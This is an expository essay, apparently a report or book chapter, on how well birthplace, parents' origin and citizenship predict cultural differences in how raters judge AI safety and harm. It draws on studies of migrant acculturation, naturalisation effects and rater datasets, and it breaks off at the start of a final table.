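With only seven groups, each group is worth 14 percentage points on a single question. Gender roles and sexual behaviour have two questions each, so their percentages are out of 14 results. Nine had converged for gender roles, eight for abortion and six for sexual behaviour. One more converged result would have put abortion level with gender roles. Further convergence after the second generation is statistically significant at the 95% level only for cooperation and family. For government, the 95% interval for the change runs from 0 to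 43 points and doesn't contain the estimate of −5, which is a reason not to rely on the smaller differences in the table.

The first generation is also an unreliable baseline. On the trust question, no group has more than 80 first-generation respondents, and there are only 19 Irish, 22 Scandinavians and 27 Poles. Small samples tend to exaggerate gaps, because chance pushes some averages far from the norm. The fourth-generation samples are mostly much larger, so measured gaps would shrink somewhat even if no attitude had changed. The survey's interviews with these first-generation migrants also began only in 1978, when the youngest were in their late thirties and many had presumably lived in America for decades, so the measured gap is what remained after a good deal of adult acculturation.

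The last column matters for anyone grouping raters. Giavazzi and colleagues prefer the adjusted figures because they want to isolate inherited culture from the effects of schooling and income, but a developer who compares raters by origin without adjusting for education will see differences from both sources. Without the adjustment, 71% of groups had converged on sexual behaviour by the fourth generation, compared with 43% with it, and abortion had almost caught up with cooperation. The order of individual attitudes in one version correlates at only 0.25 with the order in the other. How fast culture appears to change therefore depends partly on what the analyst holds constant.

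Convergence also differed by group, with German Americans converging on 79% of the attitudes and Polish Americans on 38%. It tended to be lower for groups from countries with strong family ties (a correlation of −0.62) and for groups that lived in more segregated neighbourhoods (−0.56), as the model predicts. But with only seven groups, a rank correlation must be about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant, so both results are at most suggestive.

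### How the ranking changed between versions

The first version of the paper, from May 2014, ranked several attitudes differently. In it, Giavazzi and colleagues reported that views on premarital sex, redistribution and church attendance converged quickly, and views on divorce law slowly. In the 2016 revision, all seven groups converged on divorce, but only three converged on premarital sex.

The earlier version covered only European groups and compared generations living in the same period. The later version follows one line of descent, which suits the question better but leaves fewer people in each group. Because both the groups and the method changed, it's hard to tell which change explains the different result for each attitude.

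Their explanations changed with the results. In 2014 they attributed the quick change in attitudes to premarital sex to better contraception, which gave parents less reason to teach disapproval. In 2016 they attributed the slow change to parents' wish to pass on moral values. On redistribution, the 2014 results agreed with research on East Germans, whose preferences had moved towards those of West Germans after reunification. The 2016 results agreed with research finding that immigrants keep their home country's preferences. Both sets of explanations are reasonable, but explanations they chose after seeing the rankings can't count as evidence for those rankings.

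The 2017 version added a measure of how much the spread of attitudes across the seven groups fell between the first and fourth generations. The spread fell by 72% for attitudes to homosexuality and by 73% for trust. Yet only three groups had halved their distance from the norm on homosexuality, compared with five on trust. This can happen if the groups that began far from the norm moved a long way toward it and those that began close to it did not. Under the halving rule, a group that goes from 2 points away to 1.5 has not converged, while a group that goes from 40 to 20 has, although it remains much further from the norm.

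In the final article, published in the *Journal of Economic Growth*, Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2019) keep the broad order of the 2016 revision: attitudes toward cooperation converge most, gender roles fall in the middle, and politics, sexual morality and abortion converge least. They warn that the pattern may not hold for recent migrants, who come from very different countries. This caution applies strongly to Tania, whose family came at a different time and from a different place than the people in the study.

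Fairly few findings hold across all the versions. Attitudes to cooperation converge in most groups, but only after the second generation. Views on unrestricted abortion and on government help for the poor tend to persist. For many attitudes in between, including some closely relevant to harm ratings, the rank depends on the method.

### Bangladeshi families in East London

Mesoudi and colleagues studied a community much closer to Tania's. Between 2012 and 2014 they surveyed 286 people in Tower Hamlets. Of these, 108 had grown up in Bangladesh and moved to Britain after age 14, and 79 were second-generation British Bangladeshis whose parents had both grown up in Bangladesh. The other 99, whom the researchers call non-migrants, were born in Britain to British-born parents.

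Participants rated how far they agreed with statements expressing individualism, which stresses independence, and collectivism, which stresses duties to family and group. They also read about events such as the sprinter Ben Johnson's use of steroids, and rated explanations based on character, such as an excessive drive to win, and explanations based on circumstances, such as the competitiveness of athletics. To show how close they felt to the person most important to them, they chose among pairs of circles, representing themselves and that person, that overlapped to different degrees.

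To find out how each trait is passed on, Mesoudi and colleagues compared regression models using a version of the AIC corrected for small samples. Besides age and sex, one model contained only the participant's country of birth, another only the parents', and a third both. A horizontal model added newspapers, television, internet use and education to the participant's birthplace, while a vertical model added family contact, religiosity and fluency in Bengali to the parents' birthplace. The study is one of the few that directly compare own and parental birthplace as predictors.

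| Measure (1–7) | First generation | Second generation | Non-migrants | Share of gap covered by second generation | Best-supported model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collectivism | 6.29 | 5.93 | 5.45 | 43% | Own and parents' birthplace |
| Explaining acts by circumstances | 5.16 | 4.87 | 4.38 | 37% | Own and parents' birthplace |
| Explaining acts by character | 4.94 | 5.14 | 5.27 | 61% | Own birthplace |
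| Closeness | 4.93 | 4.84 | 4.18 | 12% | Parents' birthplace |
| Individualism | 5.25 | 5.13 | 4.98 | No clear gap | Horizontal |

The closeness figures in the table come from Mesoudi, Magid and Hussain's *Correction* (2018). The original article had swapped the averages for the first generation and the non-migrants, which made the non-migrants look closest to others. The error didn't affect the regressions or the conclusions.

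Closeness had hardly changed in the second generation, and parents' birthplace predicted it better than people's own birthplace did. Both birthplaces helped predict collectivism. Collectivism was also higher among people who were more religious and who saw more of their relatives each week, which fits the idea that families pass it on. Fluency in Bengali was not as clearly linked to collectivism.

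Mesoudi and colleagues conclude that individualism spreads horizontally, since the horizontal model was by far the best for that trait. They suggest this could explain why individualism has risen in several countries while collectivism has stayed much the same. The evidence for horizontal transmission is weaker than the evidence for transmission within families. The three groups barely differed in individualism, so there was little cultural difference to transmit by any route. First-generation migrants were, if anything, slightly more individualistic than non-migrants. People who read more British newspapers scored higher on individualism, but individualistic people may also be more likely to read newspapers.

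The study has other limits. The researchers recruited through colleges, community groups and personal contacts, and the second generation was on average 13 years younger than the first. They did not match parents with their own children or survey anyone in Bangladesh. Three other tasks, on self-image, sorting objects and drawing, showed no differences between the groups. None of the measures covered harm. Still, the result is a useful guide to people like Tania, because the second generation was somewhere in the middle on most traits where the groups differed.

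### How much the parents' country still predicts

A group's attitudes can lose their link with the ancestral country without converging on the American norm. Giavazzi and colleagues therefore also tested how strongly each generation's attitudes follow those of people born in the same period in the country of origin. The table gives some of the coefficients from the 2017 version, where 0 means no link.

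| Attitude | First generation | Second generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Frequency of prayer | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Obedience as a quality in children | 0.36 | 0.08 | −0.14 |
| Church attendance | 0.31 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Whether working mothers can be close to their children | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Homosexuality | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The parents' country of origin predicts the second generation's trust almost as well as it predicts that of the migrants themselves. Its link with attitudes to obedience in children has mostly disappeared by the second generation. A record of parents' birthplace would therefore be much more useful for some questions than for others.

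The link for homosexuality is weak in every generation and doesn't fade. One possible reason is that all these regressions adjust for the respondent's religion. If Mexican parents pass on disapproval of homosexuality by raising their children Catholic, it appears in the regression as an effect of Catholicism, not of Mexican origin. Both sets of convergence figures include the same adjustment, so they too may understate what families transmit. This could matter a lot in East London, where the second generation averaged 4.1 on a seven-point scale of religiosity, much nearer to the first generation's 4.8 than to the non-migrants' 1.9.

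By the fourth generation, five of the seven American groups had converged on whether a working mother can have a warm relationship with her children, and four had converged on whether women are suited to politics. Giavazzi and colleagues think the economic gains from women's employment explain the difference, but the difference is only one group.

Studies of behaviour also find that the influence of origin persists. According to Giavazzi and colleagues, Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli (2009) showed that the culture of the ancestral country affects how much second-generation American women work and how many children they have. The effect was stronger where people from the same background lived near one another. Heather Antecol (2000) found that origin influences the gap between men's and women's employment in the first, second and later generations, though less in the later ones. Family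 size and employment also depend on wages, childcare and housing, so they are only indirect evidence of what people think is right.

### Attitudes by speed of change

The next table compares the three rankings of the American data. For the 2014 version, "fast" means that at least 70% of results had converged by the fourth generation or that the authors described convergence as quick, and "slow" means that fewer than two-thirds had converged by then. The last column marks an attitude as disputed if it is fast by one measure and slow by another.

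| Attitude | Groups converged by fourth generation (2016) | Fall in spread between groups (2017) | 2014 version | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of other people | 100% | 84% | Fast | Fast |
| Trust | 71% | 73% | Fast | Fast, but only after the second generation |
| Abortion after rape, or for health risk or fetal defect | 71% | 81% | Fast | Fast |
| Working mothers | 71% | 86% | Middle | Fairly fast |
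| Women in politics | 57% | 49% | Middle | Middle |
| Frequency of prayer | 57% | 46% | Slow | Fairly slow |
| Abortion for any reason | 43% | 29% | Slow | Slow |
| Government help for the poor | 29% | 34% | Slow | Slow |
| Divorce law | 100% | 70% | Slow | Disputed |
| Redistribution of income | 57% | 85% | Fast | Disputed |
| Church attendance | 57% | 45% | Fast | Disputed |
| Premarital sex | 43% | 68% | Fast | Disputed |
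| Homosexuality | 43% | 72% | Slow | Disputed |
| General political views | 29% | 68% | Slow | Disputed |

Six of the 14 attitudes are disputed, including the two on sexual behaviour, a subject raters often have to judge. Agreement on abortion also depended heavily on the exact wording of the question. Descendants of different groups came to agree far more about abortion after rape or for medical reasons than about abortion on request. Developers therefore can't assume that all attitudes to abortion, sex or religion change at the same speed.

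### What country of birth misses about the second generation

Grouping raters by country of birth puts Tania in the same group as a Londoner whose grandparents were Londoners. That would be correct for an attitude that changed completely in one generation. The East London results suggest that attitudes often change only about halfway in that time, and that feelings of closeness to others hardly change.

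The effect on group averages depends on the share of British-born raters who are second-generation. Suppose that raters born in Bangladesh score a set of images 0.30 points higher than Londoners with British-born parents do, and that second-generation raters score them 0.15 points higher. If one in ten British-born raters is second-generation, the measured difference between people born in Bangladesh and people born in Britain is 0.285. If half of them are, as could happen in a pool with large quotas for ethnic minorities, the difference falls to 0.225. The comparison then misses a quarter of the influence of origin, which appears instead as ordinary disagreement among British-born raters.

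## What citizenship measures

Rehana and Tania are both British citizens, but Tania became one at birth and Rehana had to apply. People acquire citizenship by birth on a state's territory, by descent from a citizen, or by naturalisation, in which a migrant applies and the state decides. Most states combine these routes, but their conditions vary widely. A rater's citizenship therefore depends on the laws of the country they live in as well as their own history.

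### The same life, different passports

Tania was born five years after her mother, Rehana, reached London. British law makes a child born in Britain a citizen if either parent is a citizen or is permanently settled there. If Rehana had moved to Germany instead, Tania's nationality might have depended on her father. When Tania was born, a child of foreign parents became German at birth only if one parent had lived in Germany legally for at least eight years (Felfe, Kocher and colleagues, 2021, *More Opportunity, More Cooperation?*).

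In Switzerland, Tania's birthplace wouldn't have counted. *Catalyst or Crown* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Pietrantuono, 2016) reports that immigrants' children are Swiss at birth only if their parents have naturalised, and that applicants at that time needed 12 years' residence. Rehana therefore couldn't have applied until Tania was seven.

The difference is greatest in the Gulf states. In the UAE, where Rehana's brother Kamal works, citizens are a small minority of residents, and foreign workers rarely naturalise however long they stay. A child born to Kamal in Dubai would ordinarily be a Bangladeshi citizen. A rater group of UAE residents would therefore consist mainly of foreigners, whom a group of UAE nationals would leave out.

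Two people who grew up on the same street can have different nationalities because of when they were born. Germany introduced its eight-year rule on 1 January 2000. Before then, a child generally needed a German parent to be German at birth. Felfe and colleagues surveyed teenagers born within a few months of that date. Among immigrants' children born in Germany, 35% of those born before the change had been German since birth, compared with 78% of those born after. For children of Turkish background, the share rose from 32% to 94%.

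Naturalisation also depends on the judgment of officials or neighbours. *Integration gaps persist despite immigrants' value assimilation* describes Nancy Holten, who was born in the Netherlands and moved to Switzerland as a child. After about 30 years there she spoke fluent Swiss German, but she had campaigned against cow bells and piglet racing. Her municipality twice refused her citizenship for failing to integrate, so a dataset grouped by nationality would have counted her as Dutch.

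Many people who qualify for citizenship never apply. Ahrens, Stampi-Bombelli and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal multi-action treatment allocation*, note that demand for naturalisation is low despite its benefits, and that some cities and states run campaigns to encourage it. One deterrent is having to give up an existing passport. *Heterogeneous Naturalization Effects of Dual Citizenship Reform in Migrant Destinations* found that Sweden's liberal 2001 reform of dual citizenship raised naturalisation rates by 6.7 percentage points, while the Netherlands' restrictive 1997 reform lowered them by 6.4 points. Migrants from the European Union and other highly developed countries accounted for most of the effect. The reforms changed which migrants counted as Swedish or Dutch, even though the migrants' upbringing was the same.

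Differences in naturalisation rates can make two populations look culturally different when they aren't. Suppose that two countries each have 80 natives, who give an image an average harm score of 1.0, and 20 migrants, who give it 1.4. The first country has naturalised 16 of its migrants and the second has naturalised four. The average among all residents is 1.08 in both countries, but the average among citizens is 1.07 in the first and 1.02 in the second. The error in these averages is small. The larger problem is that grouping raters by citizenship would count the second country's 16 other migrants as raters from the countries they left, perhaps decades ago.

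### Two passports and one answer

Dual nationality is another source of error, because raters may report whichever passport gets them better-paid work. Saakyan and colleagues raise this concern but don't estimate how often it happens.

The incentive comes from the way platforms match people to studies. Suppose Rehana has kept her Bangladeshi citizenship alongside her British one, and a platform offers British nationals more work at higher rates. If its form allows only one nationality, she has good reason to enter "British", which is true. She would have to lie about her country of birth to gain the same advantage from that question.

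If many dual nationals did this, the British group would gain migrants and the Bangladeshi group would lose some of its longest-settled emigrants. The opposite would happen if studies of Bangladeshi culture began to pay more. Membership of both groups would then depend partly on the market for crowdwork, which is unrelated to how people judge harm.

### Close votes in Switzerland

Citizenship could still be a useful variable if acquiring it changed how people think. Comparing naturalised migrants with other migrants can't show this, because the two groups would differ even if citizenship had no effect. Migrants who feel at home are more likely to apply, and officials are more likely to accept those who seem well integrated.

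Hainmueller and colleagues avoided both kinds of selection. Until 2003, voters in 46 Swiss municipalities decided citizenship applications by secret ballot, after receiving a leaflet about each applicant. An applicant who won 51% of the vote probably differed little from one who won 49%, but only the first became Swiss straight away. The researchers traced as many as they could of the 2,225 people who had faced such votes since 1970, and interviewed 768 of them.

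Many of the losers applied again later and succeeded, so a simple comparison of winners with losers understates the effect of citizenship. The correction is to divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in the share who eventually naturalised:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{won}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{lost}}}{P_{\text{won}} - P_{\text{lost}}} \approx \frac{0.14}{0.28} = 0.5$$

Here *Y* is a person's score on a scale of social integration and *P* is the share who became citizens. Applicants who narrowly won the first vote scored 0.14 points higher than those who narrowly lost and were 28 percentage points more likely to have become Swiss citizens. Dividing 0.14 by 0.28 gives an effect of 0.5, which is one standard deviation on this scale. This estimate applies only to people whose citizenship depended on the first vote, not to those who would have reapplied until they succeeded.

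An earlier article, *Naturalization fosters the long-term political integration of immigrants* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Pietrantuono, 2015), used the same interviews to study politics. The table combines results from both articles. These estimates come from a second method, which uses everyone within 15 points of the winning line and adjusts for the facts on the leaflets.

| Outcome | Effect of naturalisation |
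|---|---|
| Social integration scale | +0.51 (about one standard deviation) |
| Political integration scale | +0.61 (more than one standard deviation) |
| Voted in the last federal election | +58 percentage points |
| Political knowledge (0–1) | +0.28 |
| Belief in having influence on government (0–1) | +0.25 |
| Belongs to a group that suffers discrimination, by own account | −28 percentage points |
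| Reads Swiss newspapers rather than home-country ones (1–5) | +0.51 |
| Plans to stay in Switzerland (−1 to 1) | +0.49 |
| Member of a social club | +12 percentage points, not significant |
| Distrust of other people, local authorities and courts | Close to zero |

These effects are large, given that the average successful applicant had become Swiss more than a decade earlier. Some follow partly from the law, since non-citizens can't vote in federal elections. But naturalised migrants also knew about as much about politics as people who had been Swiss since birth.

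None of the outcomes is a moral judgment. Trust, the outcome closest to the attitudes in the migration surveys, didn't change. Citizenship might still affect safety ratings indirectly. People who feel less discriminated against may be less troubled by a joke about foreigners, and Röder and Lubbers found that Polish migrants who followed more of the host country's media became more accepting of homosexuality relative to other migrants. Nobody has tested whether either effect changes ratings of harm.

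The social effect also depended on the applicant's birthplace. It was 0.59 for applicants born abroad and 0.09, indistinguishable from zero, for those born in Switzerland. By that measure, a passport would have made much more difference to Rehana than to Tania.

### Germany's birthright reform

The German reform allows a similar comparison among people who never migrated. Felfe and colleagues visited 57 schools and had pupils aged 15 and 16 play an investment game for real money. Each pupil decided how much of €5 to send to a partner, who could return some of the proceeds. Pupils could send different amounts to partners from native and immigrant families. The main analysis covered 360 children of immigrants and compared those born in the four months before the cut-off with those born in the four months after. It used 920 native children to remove the effects of being slightly older or younger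 than classmates.

Immigrants' sons born before the reform sent €3.15 on average to partners from immigrant families and €2.75 to natives. The reform reduced this €0.40 difference by €0.26. It also led the boys to expect natives to return more, which suggests that they trusted natives more. It had no clear effect on how much the boys gave back, which the study used to measure concern for others. Immigrants' daughters favoured partners from immigrant families by about the same amount whether they were born before or after the reform.

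The boys showed greater trust, but an index of German identity, which covered language, media use, friendships and feeling German, hardly changed for either sex. The boys' school grades did improve, and Felfe and colleagues think better prospects are the most likely reason for their greater trust.

In *Caught between Cultures*, Dahl, Felfe and colleagues (2021) used survey answers from the same 57 schools to find out why girls hadn't benefited. Birthright citizenship lowered immigrant girls' life satisfaction by about a third of a standard deviation, mostly among Muslims. It made Muslim girls 14 percentage points less likely to identify as German, and their parents 15 points less likely to help them with schoolwork. Dahl and colleagues suggest that some parents responded to their daughters' new opportunities by holding the girls more firmly to traditional roles. Immigrant boys were, if anything,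 better integrated after the reform.

These estimates come from small groups, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. But if the pattern is right, the same citizenship brought some young people closer to German society and moved others further from it. A rating model with a single term for citizenship would average these opposite effects and might show no effect at all.

The reform would also provide a good way to test whether citizenship affects safety ratings. The people in these studies are now 26 or 27. A developer could recruit raters born in Germany to Turkish parents on either side of the cut-off and ask them to judge the same chatbot replies. The two groups would have had much the same upbringing but usually different citizenship at birth, so a clear difference in their ratings would be good evidence that citizenship itself matters. Later naturalisations would weaken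 the contrast, so the sample would have to be large.

### What naturalised citizens think about immigration

Researchers have studied naturalised citizens' views on immigration more than their other policy attitudes. Just and Anderson's *Dual Allegiances?* used European Social Survey data collected in 18 Western European countries between 2002 and 2011. The sample included 12,689 people born abroad, of whom 46% were citizens of the country they lived in. Higher scores in the table mean more favourable views.

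| Scale (0–10) | Born abroad, not citizens | Born abroad, citizens | Native-born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of immigration on the country | 6.55 | 5.92 | 5.07 |
| How much immigration to allow | 6.28 | 5.87 | 5.15 |

In their attitudes to immigration, naturalised migrants were about two-fifths of the way from other migrants to natives. They had usually lived in the country longer than other migrants, which could explain part of the difference. Just and Anderson paired citizens with similar non-citizens, and the citizens were still less favourable to immigration. The difference in views on how much immigration to allow was largest among people dissatisfied with the economy and disappeared among those who were fully satisfied.

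Liu and Fong (2023) found the same tendency in 17 Western and non-Western regions, and it was stronger where naturalisation was harder. A demanding procedure might change people more, or it might admit only those who already thought like natives. Matching can't distinguish between these explanations, because it can't account for characteristics the survey didn't record, such as how attached people felt to the country before they applied.

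People also naturalise for different reasons. Politi, Chipeaux and colleagues (2020), in *More Royalist Than the King?*, surveyed 566 people who had just become citizens. Those who had naturalised out of a sense of belonging tended to think that immigrants should adopt the host culture, a view associated with support for restrictive policies. Those with practical motives tended to favour more permissive policies and immigrants keeping their heritage culture. A nationality question groups both kinds of people together. It may still be worth asking when the items concern immigrants, since naturalised and other migrants are known to differ on that subject.

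### Citizenship as political membership

Nationality is a weak measure of culture, and in DIVE it predicted ratings no better than leaving culture out. The best case for using it rests on whom the ratings are meant to represent. Suppose a government is deciding what chatbots may tell people about elections, and collects ratings to learn what the public would accept. Citizens elect the legislature that makes such rules, may stand for election to it, and have a secure right to stay in the country and live under those rules. If the ratings are meant to represent citizens, citizenship is the right qualification for raters, even if non-citizens would give identical answers.

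Defining rater groups by citizenship also treats naturalised citizens fairly. Rehana qualifies for a sample of British citizens on the same terms as anyone else, and nobody has to judge whether she is culturally British. Earlier datasets' rules would often have excluded her.

However, citizens and voters aren't quite the same people. Britain lets resident Commonwealth citizens vote in general elections, so Rehana could vote there before she naturalised. Some places in the European Union let non-EU citizens who live there vote in local elections, and *Local Suffrage Increases Non-EU Citizenship Acquisition* (Alarian, 2025) found that this makes them more likely to become citizens later. A developer who wants to represent an electorate should therefore ask which elections, if any, each rater is entitled to vote in.

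The main objection to defining rater groups by citizenship is that laws and AI products also affect residents who aren't citizens. A Bangladeshi citizen who has lived in Leeds for 30 years must obey British rules on online content and sees the same chatbot replies as her neighbours. In the UAE, a sample of citizens would leave out most of the people a chatbot is likely to serve.

People disagree about how much say such residents should have. *The social and health protection of migrants in Chile* describes two opposing proposals for a new constitution. The argument for one was that including migrants helps a democracy represent everyone in the society. The other would have made foreigners wait ten years after obtaining permanent residence before voting, so that they voted with full knowledge of the country and without outside interference. That reasoning supports a residence requirement more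 than a citizenship requirement, since someone can know a country well without being a citizen.

The objection seems decisive for a commercial product, because a company serves users rather than an electorate, and an insult can hurt a user whatever passport they hold. For a state's rules, citizens or voters are the right group if the government wants to know what the electorate would accept. But if it wants to know whom a kind of output harms, leaving out non-citizens would hide some of the harm, and many of them can't object by voting in national elections.

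## What lies between a country label and a safety rating

A rater's country of birth affects their rating of an image only indirectly. Where it predicts ratings, the reason is probably that people who grow up in different countries tend to hold different attitudes, and those attitudes affect what they find harmful. Either link may be weak. Two countries may hardly differ on the attitude that matters for a particular image, or they may differ widely on an attitude that has little to do with the rating.

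If country affected ratings only through one attitude, the two links would multiply:

$$R^2_{\text{country, rating}} = R^2_{\text{country, attitude}} \times R^2_{\text{attitude, rating}}$$

Each *R*² is a share of variance. If 20% of the variation in attitudes to nudity is between countries, and those attitudes explain 10% of the variation in ratings of nude images, country would explain only 2% of the variation in ratings, even though both links are real.

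### Moral concerns and offensive comments

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) tested both links in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. They used the D3 data and grouped its 21 countries into eight regions. Each rater scored the offensiveness of 40 social media comments in English, then answered a questionnaire about six moral concerns. The two that mattered most were Care, which is concern about emotional and physical harm to others, and Purity, which is concern about bodily and spiritual contamination.

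On a scale from 0 to 4, the average offensiveness score was 1.19 in the Arab Culture region and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in Oceania and the Sinosphere, the region that includes China. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences remained when the team controlled for age, gender or socio-economic status.

The team then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups a third variable explains. For Care to mediate the regional differences, regions must differ in how much their raters care about harm, and raters who care more must give different scores. Care and Purity both met these conditions, but their estimated effects were small, at 0.034 points for Care and 0.007 for Purity, compared with a gap of 0.39 points between the highest and lowest regions.

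Davani and colleagues also split each rater's Care score into two parts:

$$\text{Care}_i = \text{Care}_c + (\text{Care}_i - \text{Care}_c)$$

The first part is the average for the rater's country, and the second is how far the rater is from that average. A rater one point above their country's average gave scores 0.14 points higher than a rater at the average (*p* < 0.001). In countries where the average was one point higher, scores were 0.27 points higher, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.087). The national estimate is nearly twice as large as the individual one, and it is uncertain largely because there are only 21 countries to compare. The data therefore don't quite support Davani and colleagues' conclusion that individual concerns matter more than national ones.

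The individual estimate suggests that Care can't explain most of the regional differences. Even if one region's average were a point higher than another's on the five-point Care scale, its raters would score comments only 0.14 points higher, about a third of the largest regional gap. Actual regional differences in Care are probably smaller than a point, because most people everywhere score high on it.

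Part of the rest may come from how raters understand the word "offensive". Half the raters received a definition of extremely offensive language, and regional differences were somewhat smaller among them than among raters who relied on their own understanding. The makeup of the rater pool may matter too. More than two-thirds of the raters in China, who gave unusually low scores, were aged 30 to 50, compared with less than half in every other country. The Arab Culture region includes the UAE, so Kamal would have counted as an Arab Culture rater.

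Overall, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in offensiveness scores, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%.

### Values, rating habits and demographics

If a country influences ratings partly through people's attitudes, a developer might do better to measure those attitudes directly. *PluriHarms* tried this with 100 raters in the United States, who all judged how harmful the same 150 chatbot prompts were and completed questionnaires on values, moral concerns and empathy. Their psychological and demographic traits, taken one at a time, explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings. Combinations of traits raised this to the 6.9% reported earlier, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%.

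About 8% of the variation in answers to World Values Survey questions lies between countries. If country affected ratings only through the measured traits, and those traits explain 6.9% of the variation in ratings, country should explain roughly 0.6% (0.08 × 0.069). In D3, countries and regions together explained 3.6%. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different tasks and raters, but it is consistent with the small mediation effects. People in different countries seem to rate differently for reasons that values questionnaires don't measure, such as, perhaps, how they use a five-point scale or how strongly an English insult affects them.

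A rater's past ratings predict their new ratings better than their demographic traits do. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual ratings in five datasets, including one on chatbot safety. One version received only the text. Another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education. A third received the text and an identification number for the rater, so it could learn each person's rating habits.

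For raters who appeared in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and the identification number improved them much more. Neither helped for new raters. The small gain from demographics came mainly from raters with unique profiles. If a dataset has only one Asian woman over 60 with a doctorate, her profile works as an identification number, and the model learns about her rather than about people like her.

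*PluriHarms* found a similar advantage for past ratings. Researchers gave 100 of a rater's scores to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had it predict the rest. Its average error was 19.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 25.4 points using the group's average scores instead. Using only a written summary of the rater's values, based on the same 100 scores, the error was 23.3 points.

This evidence against country variables is limited. All the raters in both studies were in the United States, and neither study tested birthplace, so origin might have helped where race and education did not. Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier study by Eve Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographics improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse. A developer also has no past ratings from people it hasn't recruited, so rating habits can help it predict Rehana's next rating but not decide whether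 its pool should include her.

### Countries as containers of culture

A more basic objection to country variables is that countries are poor containers of culture. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) argue that a country is a good container only if its people have similar values and those values differ from the values of people in other countries. They combined 558 studies that had used Hofstede's measures of values such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power, and found that about 80% of the variation was within countries.

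Even that figure probably understates how much individuals differ, because each data point was the average of a sample, such as a group of students or managers, and averaging hides differences within the sample. In Hofstede's original survey, country accounted for only 4.2% of the variance in individual answers.

Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions, social classes, and free or oppressed societies. Dividing countries by ethnicity doesn't solve the problem. *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2017) analysed surveys from 76 countries and found that ethnic identity predicts people's values, but that values vary more within ethnic groups than between them.

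Harm ratings show the same pattern. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters but only 1.04 for South Asian raters, and the latter was not significantly different from 1. It was higher for some narrower groups, including South Asian women (1.15) and Black raters aged 18 to 27 (1.39). Knowing only that Rehana and Tania are South Asian therefore does little to predict how they would rate an image, and how informative the label is may depend partly on their gender and age.

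Some communities also extend across borders. In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) studied nine that live on both sides of China's south-western border, and they name the Sami, Kurds and Rohingya as further examples. They draw on criticism of "methodological nationalism", the habit of treating the nation state as the natural unit of social life. Official categories can make this habit hard to notice. In the 1950s China began sorting its population into what became 56 recognised groups, whose names and boundaries don't always match the ones people use across the border.

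Any country variable can be misleading for such communities. A Rohingya woman born in Myanmar who lives in a refugee camp in Bangladesh probably has no citizenship. Her birthplace would group her with Burmese Buddhists, and her residence with Bangladeshis who have never been refugees.

However, countries can differ clearly on average even when ratings vary widely within each country, as the DICES-990 ratings showed. Suppose that 8% of the variation in an attitude lies between countries and that answers follow a bell curve. If we take one person from each of two typical countries, the person from the country with the higher average will score higher about 59% of the time, which is little better than chance. But if we survey 500 people in each country, the difference between the two averages will usually be about five times its standard error. In D3, country and region explained less than 4%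 of the variance, yet nearly every pair of regions differed.

National averages probably differ because many influences on attitudes are national. Taras and colleagues acknowledge that schools, media and political institutions have tended to follow national borders, even if migration and global entertainment are weakening the pattern. A country label is therefore a reasonable way to describe a large group, but a poor way to describe one of its members. The objection to country labels is strongest for datasets with three or five raters per country.

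### Religion, language, region and self-description

Developers could ask about other parts of a person's background in addition to, or instead of, their country. These questions are most valuable for people like Tania.

Asking about religion can capture something a rater's parents may have passed on, since the second generation in East London was nearly as religious as the first. It also distinguishes between people born in the same country, such as Bangladeshi Muslims and Hindus. A developer would need to ask raters both which religion they belong to and how important it is to them, because a devout Muslim and a lapsed one may react quite differently to the same cartoon. But religion can't replace country, since Muslims in Albania and Saudi Arabia live under very different laws and customs. Religion also doesn't matter for every item. In *PluriHarms*, the importance of religion was not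 a significant predictor of harm ratings on its own.

Language is a tempting substitute because a developer can often observe it without asking. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether chatbots reflect local values by treating a question in Danish as if it came from a Dane. They note that this approach is ambiguous for languages spoken in several countries. People in Portugal and Brazil, for example, share a language but answer values surveys differently. For Tania, knowing her native language adds nothing to knowing her birthplace. The language she speaks with her parents would reveal her family's origin, but fluency in Bengali did not clearly predict attitudes in East London. Language is more useful for establishing who can understand an item, since someone who knows no Bengali can't judge how insulting a Bengali slur is.

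Adding a region can make a country label more precise when the country contains very different societies. Britain created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience, so raters from Kano in the north and Lagos in the south may have little in common. Saakyan and colleagues recommend using finer regional information where it is available. For the second generation, the relevant regions are where their parents came from and where they themselves grew up. A childhood in Tower Hamlets, for example, involves more contact with other Bangladeshi families than one in rural Wales. However, using smaller regions requires more raters, and those regions may not differ much from their neighbours, as Taras and colleagues point out.

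Of these variables, only self-described culture lets Tania decide whether she is British, Bangladeshi or both. Saakyan and colleagues would prefer it, or a survey of values, to any country variable, but none of their eight datasets recorded it. It captures some of what Berry's acculturation strategies describe, such as whether Tania wants to keep her family's culture. But she might call herself Bangladeshi and still judge sexual images much as her British friends do. Self-described culture is therefore worth recording alongside parents' birthplace, but using it as a replacement is risky.

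### Predictions by type of harm

No published study appears to have compared migrants' safety ratings by generation or by years since arrival. The table therefore gives predictions based on research on attitudes. "Origin" means that a person's ratings should be closer to the average in their country of origin than to the average in their country of residence, and "residence" means the reverse.

| Type of harm | What a judgment draws on | Prediction for people who migrated as adults | Prediction for the second generation |
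|---|---|---|---|
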